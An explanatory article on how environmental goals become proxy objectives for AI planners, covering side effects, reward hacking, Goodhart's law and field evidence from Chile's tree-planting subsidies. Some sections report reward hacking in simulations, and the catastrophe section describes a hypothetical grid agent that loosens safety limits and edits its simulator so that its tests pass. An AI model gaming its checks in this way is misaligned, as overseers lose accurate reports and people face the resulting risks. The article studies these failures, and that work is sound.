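# Specifying the objective of an AI system for environmental management: proxy targets, side effects and goal revision

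## How an environmental goal becomes a target a machine can optimise

AI systems for environmental management recommend, and in a few cases carry out, decisions about land, water and wildlife, including how many fish a fleet may catch, which sites to protect and where to plant trees. Each system needs an objective, which is a quantity it can calculate and maximise. People who manage landscapes rarely have one. A manager may want "a healthy landscape", but a program cannot calculate that, so someone has to replace the phrase with a number, such as the tonnes of carbon the land stores in a year.

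The number used to represent an environmental goal leaves things out, and a program that optimises it well can damage what was left out. This may harm an ecosystem or the people who depend on it for their living. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, study this as the problem of specifying an objective. Governments met the same problem earlier in quotas, subsidies and carbon accounting. Proposed remedies include further objectives, fixed limits, penalties for unplanned change, and ways for people to revise the objective once they discover harm.

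### The parts of a decision problem

The textbook case is a fishery, where a manager observes the fish stock each year and sets a quota. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* (Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues, 2021) uses this problem to introduce ecologists to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to choose the actions that earn the most reward over time. The formal description of the problem has six parts.

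| Term | Meaning | In the fishery |
|---|---|---|
| State | The description of the world from which the system works | The size of the fish stock |
| Action | Something the system may choose to do | This year's quota |
| Transition | The rule, often partly random, that leads from one state and action to the next state | The fish that remain breed, and the stock grows or shrinks |
| Reward | The number the system receives after each action | The fish caught that year |
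| Discount factor | A number, at most 1, that multiplies a reward once for every year of delay | The weight of next year's catch against this year's |
| Policy | A rule that gives an action for every state | A quota for every possible stock size |

The objective is then the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is this year's catch, r₁ is next year's, and γ is the discount factor. The system searches for the policy that maximises this value. A small change in γ has a large effect over long periods. A catch of 100 tonnes fifty years from now adds about 8 tonnes to the sum if γ is 0.95, and about 61 if γ is 0.99.

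For a simple fishery, mathematicians can work out the best policy exactly. It leaves a fixed number of fish in the water every year. The quota is the surplus above that number, or zero if the stock is below it. In the basic growth model that *Pretty darn good control* (2023) describes, a stock grows fastest at half the size its habitat can support, so the best policy keeps it at that level, though a discount factor below 1 shifts the level somewhat. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning system without giving it the growth equation. Over 100 simulated runs, its total catch was indistinguishable from that of the best policy. Its quotas were slightly too low, mostly at large stock sizes that the simulations rarely reached.

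Lapeyrolerie and colleagues then asked what quotas their system would have set for Argentine hake, a stock that fell markedly between 1986 and 2014. The system would have allowed much less fishing than took place over most of those years, and would have closed the fishery once the stock was low enough. They acknowledge that nobody can know whether the hake would have recovered. Still, the exercise shows that the goal of maximising catch can itself give a reason to protect fish, because those left in the water can be caught in later years.

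That reason applies only to the hake. Seabirds that feed on the same fish appear in neither the state nor the reward. If a quota leaves them short of food, their decline is a side effect, meaning a change the system causes in something its objective leaves out. Catch is a proxy target here, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. The true objective is what the people concerned would want on full consideration. It might include steady incomes, food and a sea that still has birds, but nobody has ever written down such an objective in full.

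### What the designer settles first

Someone has to decide what to measure before a machine can optimise anything, and even simple counts can be wrong. When the charity Save the Elephants used image-recognition software to check an aerial survey in Kenya, it found that human surveys had missed about a third of the elephants and three-quarters of the oryx, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Environmental groups embrace AI, even as they warn of data centre impacts*. A plan based on the human counts would have undervalued oryx habitat far more than elephant habitat. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Sustainability risks and allocative harms* adds that the most disadvantaged populations tend to be the least represented in digital data, and warns that a model developed for a large industrial farm can give flawed advice on a small one.

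Choosing what to measure also involves deciding what things are worth. In *RL-Driven Sustainable Land-Use Allocation for the Lake Malawi Basin*, Yao (2026) trained a reinforcement learning system to rearrange land use in a square 25 kilometres across on the lake's western shore. The system was trained to maximise "ecosystem service value", an estimate in dollars of the benefits that each type of land provides. Yao took the relative values of land types from global studies and scaled them to a single valuation of a wetland in Malawi. This put the value of a hectare of trees at $238 a year and a hectare of buildings at $295. A system that maximises the total is therefore rewarded for replacing forest with buildings.

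When the system was rewarded for dollar value alone, it spread buildings across the map. Yao then added rewards for keeping each land type in connected blocks and for trees along the shore, and the new buildings appeared in clusters. In the main version of the experiment, Yao also raised the value of cropland by 35 per cent to reflect an assumed benefit of regenerative farming, and the system mostly converted land to crops. The first run used different training settings, so the comparison is not exact. Apart from those settings, only the estimated value of cropland and the terms of the reward changed between runs, while the land and the people on it stayed the same.

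The list of permitted actions affects the outcome as much as the reward does. Yao's system could not alter water or wetland, or put new crops or buildings beside the lake, but it could convert rangeland, which covered about a fifth of the area. Another safeguard was meant to stop a training episode if the land's total evaporation fell too far, but it could never take effect because Yao set the tolerance at 100 per cent, which no plan could exceed. Anyone who checks such a system has to look at the value of each limit as well as whether it exists.

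In fisheries, the list of actions a system can choose from can exclude a whole way of managing. *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design* (2024) notes that Indigenous strategies such as rotational harvests, in which people fish different places in turn, fall outside conventional methods for evaluating management. A system that can only set one yearly quota for the whole stock cannot propose a rotation, even if it would work well.

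The target also needs boundaries in area and time. If a project moves livestock onto land just outside the mapped area, the calculation omits the damage there. If the plan runs for thirty years, the calculation counts only part of the growth of a wood that takes eighty years to mature. Sometimes the period is undefined. *Beyond Expected Value* (Quintero Ossa, Silvestro and colleagues, 2026) cautions that the 340 decision steps in the latest version of CAPTAIN, a program for choosing protected areas, do not correspond to particular dates.

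### Whose interests the choices serve

In *Power and Accountability in Reinforcement Learning Applications to Environmental Policy*, Chapman, Scoville and colleagues (2022) argue that each of these seemingly technical settings is also an exercise of power. They adapt a scheme from the political theorist Steven Lukes. Whoever sets the reward has decision-making power, because the reward favours one party's interest over another's. Whoever determines what sorts of reward and simulated environment are available to choose from has agenda-setting power. They call the ability to shape what everyone takes for granted "world-making" power, which in a reinforcement learning problem means shaping the states, actions and transitions.

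Suppose the state of the fishery is described by one number, the size of the stock. Two quotas that produce the same catch are then equally good to the system, even if one supports forty small boats and the other supports two large ones. The owners of the small boats could win a public debate about the quota and still lose out, because the system cannot represent what they were arguing about. A designer could describe the stock as part of a wider ecological and social system, or replace the quota with closures that move from place to place. Chapman and colleagues point out that either change would alter the solution, and therefore the real fishery.

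Their second case is a model of the whole planet, in which a system chooses among a carbon tax, subsidies for renewable energy and protection of nature. Reinforcement learning, unlike a climate projection, requires a list of possible actions, and companies have a financial interest in which actions are included. The worry is that governments will come to depend on privately owned tools, so that the firms that own them help to define the problem, even though elected officials keep the final say.

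Chapman and colleagues concede that much of this is older than AI, since powerful people already decided which version of an environmental problem counted. On their account, reinforcement learning adds new parties, the developers, and a policy that outsiders find hard to question. If a fish stock collapses under quotas that such a system recommended, a negligence claim would require proof that the harm was foreseeable. A developer could reply that the policy came out of the system's interaction with its environment and that nobody could have foreseen it.

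That defence looks weaker for some systems than for others. The fishery system of Lapeyrolerie and colleagues stops learning when training ends, so a regulator could test it on every stock size before using it. Its state is a single number, so the researchers could draw the entire policy as a curve. Adding seabirds, boats and several species would make the description of the state more complete, but nobody could draw the resulting policy, and the people affected would find it harder to check.

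Chapman and colleagues make a conceptual argument and report no fishery in which these things happened. They recommend consulting the communities that depend on the resource while the problem is still being formulated, keeping code and training records open, and establishing in law who is accountable for the outcome.

### Which systems are in use

Wildlife agencies have used optimisation for decades, mostly dynamic programming. This method uses an explicit model to compute the best action for every state, counting the value of the states that each action leads to. It works well when a few numbers describe the state and becomes unmanageable when it takes many. The US government has used it since 1995 to set duck-hunting seasons, choosing among a handful of standard packages of rules, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024). The system is still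 current, as the agency's *Process for Authorizing Seasonal Migratory Game Bird Hunting* (2026) changes the paperwork but keeps the decision frameworks and the yearly decisions on harvest levels.

Reinforcement learning can handle larger problems, but in conservation planning it has mostly remained a research topic. In 2022 Chapman and colleagues called it "primarily a proposed, rather than implemented, idea", and later studies fit that description. CAPTAIN's developers applied it to Madagascar, but in The Conversation's *We built an AI tool to help set priorities for conservation* they call the work an experiment and hope it can guide planning. The newest version, from November 2026, learns in a simulation of New Zealand's seas. Quintero Ossa and colleagues intend such tools to inform human decision-makers, who still have to deal with the law, the politics and the people affected. Yao likewise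 presents the Lake Malawi system as a way to compare scenarios.

General-purpose AI, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents, works from a user's typed instructions, so nobody has to write a reward function for each environmental task. *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty* (2026) proposes using language models at the first stage of planning, when researchers and local people are still working out what the problem is, and tests the idea on two hypothetical cases, one about a lake and one about an electricity market. It judges the models "more suitable as decision aids rather than stand-alone planners", citing their unreliability over long plans. That judgement is based on research with earlier models, and the technology has moved quickly, so it is a poor guide to what an agent could now do in managing a landscape.

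For now, AI is more likely to influence environmental decisions through documents than by acting directly. In Bizcommunity's *AI in nature conservation*, specialists in South African biodiversity say chatbots can write environmental impact assessments, which inform decisions about land development, and call this a tempting shortcut. Most of the AI that conservation groups use every day only makes observations, and people decide what to do with them. Reuters interviewed 15 large environmental and development organisations for a report in The Straits Times, and all of them used AI in some form. The uses described are mainly fire alerts, wildlife counts and data analysis. One exception is COTSbot, a robot submarine on the Great Barrier Reef that Chapman and colleagues describe, which finds crown-of-thorns starfish by itself and kills them by injection.

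The evidence available about harm depends on which systems have been deployed. For planners that learn their own policies, it comes from simulations. Evidence from real landscapes concerns human institutions and older software, and it applies to AI only where the same mechanism operates.

### A district of 1,000 hectares

An invented district of 1,000 hectares, with 700 of grazed grassland and 300 of natural forest, illustrates the mechanisms. The manager may also establish plantations, which are rows of fast-growing trees. All the figures are made up, and the biodiversity points are a simple score not based on any real index.

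| Land cover | Hectares at the start | Carbon gain per hectare (tonnes a year) | Biodiversity points per hectare | Supports herders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plantation | 0 | 10 | 0.1 | No |
| Natural forest | 300 | 6 | 0.9 | No |
| Grassland | 700 | 1 | 0.6 | Yes |

The state is the number of hectares of plantation (p), natural forest (f) and grassland (g), which always add up to 1,000. An action converts some hectares from one cover to another. The yearly carbon gain in tonnes is 10p + 6f + g, and the biodiversity score is 0.1p + 0.9f + 0.6g. At the start, the forest gains 1,800 tonnes of carbon a year and the grassland 700, for a district total of 2,500. The forest contributes 270 biodiversity points and the grassland 420, for a total of 690.

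The manager still wants a healthy landscape, but gives the system the yearly carbon gain as its reward because a funder will pay for carbon and a satellite can help to estimate it. Neither the biodiversity score nor the herders now have any influence on the system's decisions.

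## Why maximising one measured quantity damages what is left out

In the 1,000-hectare district, the system's reward is the yearly carbon gain in tonnes, 10p + 6f + g, where p, f and g are the hectares of plantation, natural forest and grassland. Turning a hectare of grassland into plantation adds 9 tonnes, and turning a hectare of natural forest into plantation adds 4, however much plantation there already is. The plan with the highest reward therefore turns the whole district into plantation.

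The yearly carbon gain rises from 2,500 tonnes to 10,000. The biodiversity score falls from 690 points to 100, the lowest that any mix of the three land covers can produce, and the grazing land shrinks from 700 hectares to none. Nobody meant any harm and the software made no mistake, but the plan loses no reward by removing biodiversity and herding.

If the system first converts the land that gains the most carbon per hectare, it starts with the grassland. Converting those 700 hectares brings 6,300 extra tonnes of carbon and reduces biodiversity by 350 points, or about 56 points for every 1,000 tonnes. Converting the 300 hectares of forest then brings only 1,200 extra tonnes and reduces biodiversity by 240 points, or 200 points for every 1,000 tonnes. A system that maximises carbon still converts the forest, although this does more damage per tonne.

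The result also depends on which land cover scores best. If natural forest gained 11 tonnes a hectare instead of 6, the same system would cover the district in natural forest and the biodiversity score would rise to 900, but the herders would still lose all their land. Anything left out of the objective is unprotected, and what happens to it depends on the rest of the problem.

### Russell's general statement

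The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* that if the objective depends on only some of the variables in a problem, an optimising system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be very bad for them. As in the district, as long as a little less of the omitted thing yields a little more of the target, the best plan has less of it, and the reductions stop only at a physical limit. This does not always happen, because reducing some omitted things does not increase the target.

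In a thought experiment usually credited to Russell, people ask a powerful AI to make the oceans less acidic, and acidity is the only quantity in its objective. A chemical process that reduces acidity within a year but uses up part of the oxygen in the atmosphere then scores higher than one that takes fifty years and leaves the air unchanged. Adding oxygen to the objective would fix this case, but someone would have to think of oxygen beforehand.

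Russell argues in *If We Succeed* (2022) that this kind of harm requires only a very competent machine and people who cannot state their preferences completely and correctly. The machine does not have to be conscious or invent its own goals.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has objected that a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal would have to understand the problems it was causing. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, replies that a machine may well be aware of those problems but not treat them as problems, because they concern things people left out of its goal. Even a perfect forecast of the herders' incomes would not change the system's plan for the district, because incomes do not enter the reward. Russell's reply applies to a system that takes the stated objective as final, but Brooks's objection has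 more force against one that works from typed instructions, since it may use what it has learned about people to interpret them.

### A theorem about incomplete objectives

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which an incomplete objective is certain to do harm. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but gives a robot an objective that includes only J of them (J < L). The attributes draw on shared resources, represented by a cost function C that rises with every attribute and may not exceed zero. Once the resources are fully in use, raising one attribute requires lowering another. The robot changes the world gradually and eventually raises its objective as high as the limit allows.

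Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first show that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its minimum. If the final state left some omitted attribute above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective, and score higher, so that state would not be final. They point out that this may not be a bad outcome, since the gain could be worth more to the person than the loss.

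Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need two more conditions to guarantee harm. The first is, roughly, that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to something either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level of utility u, the set of possible states worth at least u must be compact, which here means that no attribute can grow or shrink without end inside it. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. For any level of utility, however low, optimising the incomplete objective takes the person to that level or below it if the omitted attribute's minimum is low enough. This holds for every choice of J attributes and every method of optimisation. Where the compactness condition fails, they can construct an incomplete objective that a robot could maximise while the person's utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

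Diminishing returns are one way to satisfy the compactness condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ),

where U is the person's utility and sᵢ is the amount of attribute i. Sensitivity is the extra utility from spending slightly more of the shared resources on that attribute. The condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows and eventually approaches zero. The proof also assumes that each attribute contributes separately to utility and to cost, and that adding more of an attribute never becomes almost free.

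### Why things can improve before they get worse

Diminishing returns also explain why a proxy target can look like a success for some time. Suppose the people of the district value carbon (C), biodiversity (B) and grazing land (G) according to an invented formula:

value = √(C/2,500) + √(B/690) + √(G/700)

Each quantity is divided by its starting level, so the total at the start is 3. Because of the square roots, each further gain in a quantity adds less to the total and each further loss subtracts more. The system converts grassland first and then forest.

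| Hectares of plantation | Carbon gain (tonnes a year) | Biodiversity points | Grazing land (hectares) | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,500 | 690 | 700 | 3.00 |
| 250 | 4,750 | 565 | 450 | 3.09 |
| 700 | 8,800 | 340 | 0 | 2.58 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 0 | 2.38 |

The first hectare of plantation raises carbon by 0.36 per cent and reduces grazing land by 0.14 per cent and biodiversity by 0.07 per cent, so people are better off. At about 250 hectares, the gain from adding another hectare equals the loss. Beyond about 510 hectares, people are worse off than before the project began. The reward rises by 9 tonnes with every hectare until the grassland runs out, so it doesn't reflect either point. A manager who reviewed the project at 200 hectares and asked the herders would hear mostly good news, and might reasonably decide to expand it.

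Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example, a system that ranks online posts, follows the same course. Its objective includes advertising revenue and quality of engagement but leaves out diversity of content and community well-being. The total value of all four rises at first, levels off and then falls below where it started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every possible pair of these attributes as the objective, and the losses eventually outweighed the gains each time.

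Grazing land in the district cannot fall below zero, so the value stops at 2.38. The theorem's unlimited losses occur only if an omitted attribute can keep getting worse, but land, water and wildlife populations all have a lower limit. The theorem alone therefore does not prove that optimising carbon leaves such a district worse off. That depends on how much harm reaching the limit does, which may be severe for a herder left with no grazing land.

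The result also fails for goods that do not compete with the target. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that every attribute uses some of the shared resources, but real goods do not always do so. The fishery's seabirds, for instance, can eat some of the fish that a catch-maximising system leaves in the water. An ecologist can often find out whether an omitted good needs the same land, water or money as the target before anyone runs an optimiser. The theorem also assumes that the objective never changes, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a person who keeps updating the objective can do better.

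### Experiments with more capable agents

The theorem describes a robot that optimises to the limit, but real systems stop short of that. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether better optimisers do more damage. They studied reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. Researchers had already collected many examples of reward hacking but had done little systematic work on when it happens.

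"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" reports experiments in four simulated environments, covering road traffic, the response to COVID-19, insulin doses for a diabetic patient and the Atari game Riverraid. The paper trains agents on nine faulty rewards and scores their behaviour by the intended reward. It sorts the faults into three types. The examples in the third column are invented, apart from the one about acceleration, which comes from the paper.

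| Type of fault | Example from the traffic simulation | Environmental example | Proxies tested | True reward fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights: the right quantities with the wrong relative importance | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Too small a penalty for acceleration, which allows higher carbon emissions | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong concept: a different quantity stands in for the intended one | Average speed instead of commuting time | Area under trees instead of the health of a forest | 4 | 3 |
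| Wrong scope: the right quantity over too small an area or period | Speed measured only near a junction | Pollution measured at one point on a river | 1 | 1 |

The clearest case is a motorway where cars join from a slip road. The intended goal was a short average commute, and the proxy was a high average speed. Agents with small neural networks let the car they controlled join the traffic, which slowed the others slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped it on the slip road. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the motorway no longer had to slow down, but the people in the stopped car never got to work.

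Pan and colleagues varied network size by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. As the networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. For four of those it fell suddenly, because the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour at a certain size. They also tested other kinds of capability. With finer control over acceleration, a traffic agent scored about the same on the proxy but worse on the true reward. In Riverraid, longer training helped at first and then did harm. Most of the proxies correlated strongly with the true reward, so a designer who checked the correlation beforehand would have had no warning.

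Some of the more capable agents did better on both the proxy and the true reward. When Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane in Riverraid for surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger networks flew more skilfully and also scored more points, which were the true reward. Even the harm in the COVID simulation is debatable. The larger network kept both infections and restrictions low on average by imposing restrictions earlier. This counted as a failure because the true reward included the political damage from restrictions imposed before visible signs of illness, but some public health officials might have preferred that policy.

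Nine proxies are too few to rank the types of fault, though wrong weights caused a fall in one case out of four and the other two types together caused one in four out of five. The experiments are several years old, and none involved land or wildlife. The sudden falls still matter for environmental management because an agency that tests a weak planner, finds it harmless and then buys a stronger one with the same objective cannot assume that the test still applies.

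### The geometry of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once it becomes a target. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for this effect in thousands of small artificial decision problems made of grids, trees and random networks of states. They gave each problem a true reward and a series of proxies that differed from it by varying amounts, then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure and tracked the true reward. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as the pressure increased. This figure applies to the problems they generated and is not an estimate of the failure rate in real systems.

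"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" explains geometrically why optimising a proxy can eventually reduce the true reward. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. A reward is a direction in this space, and a policy earns more the further it lies in that direction. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction from inside the solid improves both at first. Eventually the optimisation reaches a face and has to turn along it. It then follows the best available direction for the proxy, which may lead away from the true reward.

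This can happen without diminishing returns, as in the district. If we leave the herders aside and define the true value as the carbon gain plus ten times the biodiversity score, it starts at 9,400. Turning a hectare of grassland into plantation adds 9 tonnes of carbon and removes half a biodiversity point, for a net gain of 4. The value rises to 12,200 by the time the grassland runs out and only forest remains to convert. Converting a hectare of forest adds 4 tonnes and removes 0.8 of a point, for a net loss of 4, so the value falls to 11,000.

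Karwowski and colleagues used the geometry to work out when to stop. Their rule applies to the next step of the optimisation, and ends the process if

ΔJ ÷ ‖Δη‖ < sin(θ) × ‖R‖

Here ΔJ is the proxy reward that the step would add, ‖Δη‖ is how far the step would move the policy, and ‖R‖ is the size of the proxy reward, counting only the part that the policy can affect. The angle θ is the largest error the designer thinks the proxy could have. The system stops once further changes in behaviour bring too little extra reward to justify trusting the proxy. In the district, the gain from each hectare drops from 9 tonnes to 4 when the grassland is gone. A threshold between those figures would save the forest, but the herders would already have lost the grassland.

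The rule prevented the fall in all their experiments, but on average it gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the type and size of the problem. This is because it stops as soon as any possible true reward within the angle θ could begin to fall, even if most of the others would go on rising. The rule also needs a correct θ. If the proxy is further from the true reward than the designer believed, the guarantee no longer holds, and the system may do as much harm as one with no stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgement of the true reward. For carbon, that would mean asking people about the things the carbon target left out, and the manager could then also add some of them to the objective.

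### From harm to catastrophe

Most known cases of reward hacking are harmless, and designers usually fix them by changing the reward. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask what happens when the agent is so capable that a first mistake could be a disaster. They call an objective consequentialist if it scores only outcomes and ignores the actions that produced them, as a reward for tonnes of carbon does. Training a system to copy the decisions of experienced rangers is not consequentialist in this sense.

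Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. "Contemporary value" is the best result people can expect from a policy that reflects no information about the world or about what they want. Their example is a robot with random, untrained controls, which falls over and lies there, useless and harmless. They treat contemporary value as the value of the world before anyone has deployed the AI. "Primordial value" is the best result people can expect when a highly capable agent maximises an objective unrelated to their wishes. Such an agent would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary target, with results far worse than contemporary value. A catastrophe is any result below a safety threshold that lies between the two values. The threshold can be as high as contemporary value, so the definition also covers a result that leaves people only slightly worse off than they would have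 been without the AI. The word fits best when the two baselines are far apart, and these are the cases the researchers have in mind.

Marklund and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, and the number of outages falls. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The agent's reward is now higher than ever, but the grid is at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent that acted at random could hardly have caused this, since it would struggle to get even one change to the code accepted. The utility company could rule out this trick once it knew about it, but Marklund and colleagues argue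 that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

They use that argument to calculate how much information a designer has to communicate. To keep a fully capable agent above the safety threshold, a proxy must carry at least D/p bits of information about what people truly want. Here p is the highest chance, averaged over the possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. The quantity D grows with the gap between the safety threshold and the primordial value, and is roughly proportional to the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome. D is divided by p because a safe outcome may turn out to be impossible to reach, so the designer needs a list of alternatives. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the list must contain about a million.

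How alarming this is depends on the numbers. If the maximum value is 1, the safety threshold is 0.5 and the figure representing the primordial value is 0.001, then D is about 4 bits. With p at one in a million, the minimum is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is smaller than many photo files. Marklund and colleagues consider much larger quantities. For a coding agent, an outcome is the entire future record of requests, data and test logs. They suggest that specifying one outcome could take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of entries. These figures are illustrative guesses, and nobody has measured the quantities for a real system.

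The proof also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Human preferences are more regular, since someone who objects to one plan because it drives out the herders will probably object to the next plan that does so. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which outcomes fall into groups of equal value, so that learning the value of one outcome reveals the value of every other outcome in its group. They argue that the amount of information required can be just as large, because the outcomes in a group may all be attainable or unattainable together. This version still treats the values of different groups as unrelated, and the researchers leave a fuller treatment of generalisation to later work. The more a learned reward can generalise from a modest number of human judgements to new situations, the less the theorem applies to it.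 The theorem also assumes that what people want is statistically independent of what is attainable.

Their other main result is more hopeful. They consider an agent that earns proxy reward but is penalised for moving away from the best uninformed policies, with a number λ setting how hard it optimises. However few bits the designer can communicate, some proxy and some value of λ above zero leave people better off than contemporary value, provided that some of those uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' law. In the district, a planner allowed to convert only 250 hectares raises the value to people from 3.00 to 3.09, while one with no limit lowers it to 2.38. The theorem shows that a suitable limit exists but gives no way to find it. The figure of 250 hectares came from the formula for what people value, which a real manager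 would not have.

### How closely real systems fit the theory

Marklund and colleagues write that their results cover any objective that current industrial methods produce, whether engineers write it by hand or a system learns it from human feedback. Developers usually train a system for a limited time and freeze it before deployment. After that, it no longer learns or explicitly maximises anything. Some researchers worry that a frozen system could still behave as if it were pursuing an objective. Marklund and colleagues say that identifying the conditions under which such systems are safe is an open problem. Their theorem does not cover an objective that people keep updating while the system is in use.

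Environmental planners are even less like the agent in the theorem. A poor plan from Yao's Lake Malawi system wasted some computing time but destroyed no forest, and the US government reviews its duck-hunting rules every year. A system that can only set fishing quotas cannot rewrite the software that counts the fish. The grid agent, by contrast, had access to the code that measured its performance and could rewrite it.

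A carbon payment may be the closest thing in land management to a fixed objective based only on outcomes. A government or company promises a set price per tonne for many years and lets landowners decide how to earn it. The landowners do the optimising, with local knowledge and a financial interest in the result. The field evidence from tree planting comes from schemes of roughly this kind.

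## What carbon targets have done to ecosystems and communities

Evidence of what carbon and tree-planting targets do to landscapes comes from decisions made by governments, companies and landowners, not by AI systems. Governments pay for planting, and companies buy credits for the carbon that new trees absorb. This evidence can show whether people who pursue such a target damage what it leaves out, and under what conditions. An AI planner with the same target would face the same trade-offs, because a hectare of plantation would still replace a hectare of something else.

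The record cannot show how far an AI would go in pursuing a carbon target. Landowners have limited money and attention, and many ignore payments for planting trees or would have planted without them. An AI that controlled a whole district could do so much more thoroughly, though it might also avoid mistakes that landowners make because they lack information. Many of the measurements concern tree planting in general, including timber plantations. Trees use the same amount of water whatever the motive for planting them, but to attribute damage to a carbon target, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it.

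### Chile's payments for planting trees

Researchers have made such an estimate for Chile. From 1974 to 2012, under Decree Law 701, the government paid landowners 75 per cent of the cost of planting trees and helped them maintain the plantations. The law restricted payments for land that was already forested, but enforcement was lax and underfunded. Some companies and landowners engaged in reward hacking by clearing native forest, using the land for something else, such as farming, and then planting trees there with the subsidy.

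Robert Heilmayr, Cristian Echeverría and Eric Lambin published the study in 2020, and Stanford University's *Poorly designed tree-planting campaigns could do more harm than good* summarises it. They mapped land use in central and southern Chile using satellite images from 1986, 2001 and 2011. From about 112,000 map points, they estimated how strongly the profit from each land use influenced owners' choices. They then simulated the whole period 1,000 times under each of three sets of rules. The first, which is close to what happened, had the subsidy and no protection for native forest. The second had no subsidy, and the third had a subsidy that never paid for planting on native forest.

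| Difference by 2011 from having no subsidy | Subsidy without forest protection | Subsidy with perfect enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Plantation (hectares) | +41,500 | +29,300 |
| Native forest (hectares) | −12,200 | −1,700 |
| Shrubland (hectares) | −8,600 | −8,200 |
| Farmland (hectares) | −20,800 | −19,500 |
| Carbon in plants above ground (tonnes) | −46,000 | +573,000 |

The subsidy increased the area under trees but probably did not increase carbon storage. The estimated effect was a loss of 46,000 tonnes of carbon, plus or minus 87,000 tonnes, so the true effect could be a small gain or a small loss. Biodiversity declined slightly, because native forest sites have 14 to 41 per cent more plant species than similar plantation sites. Perfect enforcement would have produced a clear gain in carbon and avoided 78 per cent of the damage to biodiversity.

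The effect on carbon depends on where the trees were planted. In the temperate rainforests of Los Ríos, in the south, native forest holds an average of 146 tonnes of carbon per hectare above ground, while nearby plantations hold 37, averaged over the cycle of planting and felling. In drier regions further north, however, intensively managed plantations hold more carbon than the natural forest. Chile was paying for planting, which is a poor proxy for both carbon and biodiversity. A planner that maximised stored carbon would have left the southern rainforest alone if it used accurate regional figures, but even with those figures it would have had a reason to replace the natural forest further north.

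Chile lost about 260,000 hectares of native forest over the period, after subtracting regrowth, and in the simulations the subsidy caused 4.7 per cent of this loss. Forestry was profitable enough that owners would have planted about 97 per cent of the new plantations without the subsidy. The government therefore spent about 30 times its average payment per hectare for each additional hectare the subsidy produced. Heilmayr and his colleagues had no records of which properties received payments, and they assumed that owners respond to a subsidy as they would to any equal rise in profit. They also left out other state support for forestry, so the government's total influence was probably larger.

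### Habitats that new trees replace

The Australian ecologist David Lindenmayer and his colleagues coined the word "bio-perversities" for such harms to biodiversity. *Avoiding bio-perversity from carbon sequestration solutions* (2012) describes three that could follow if people plant trees only to absorb carbon. Landowners may clear native vegetation to make room for plantations, the planted species may become invasive, and the plantations may disrupt natural processes such as fire and the flow of water. Pines that spread into grassland, for example, can carry a ground fire into the tree canopy, releasing the carbon that the trees had stored.

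Lindenmayer and his colleagues trace these outcomes to three common mistakes in environmental management: focusing on a single value, failing to measure ecological uncertainty, and failing to anticipate how people will respond. The Chilean owners who cleared forest before planting are an example of the third. A more complete ecological model would not have predicted their behaviour without also representing the subsidy's rules and the owners' interest in getting round them.

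The paper was a warning at the start of a rush to plant that its authors expected, and it did not measure how often the harm occurs. Lindenmayer said the group did not oppose plantations. In *Carbon rush 'could harm wildlife'* (2012), he said that plantations can be useful if they are properly planned and located, especially if they reduce logging in native forests.

*Uncooling the planet* (2025) notes that tree-planting initiatives frequently choose open landscapes in the mistaken belief that they are degraded forest. African savannas are naturally open, and grazing animals help maintain the light their grasses need. Shade from planted trees removes the grasses and the species that depend on them. An error in the starting map can cause this harm even if the objective includes biodiversity, because planting trees on an ancient savanna labelled as damaged forest will look like restoration.

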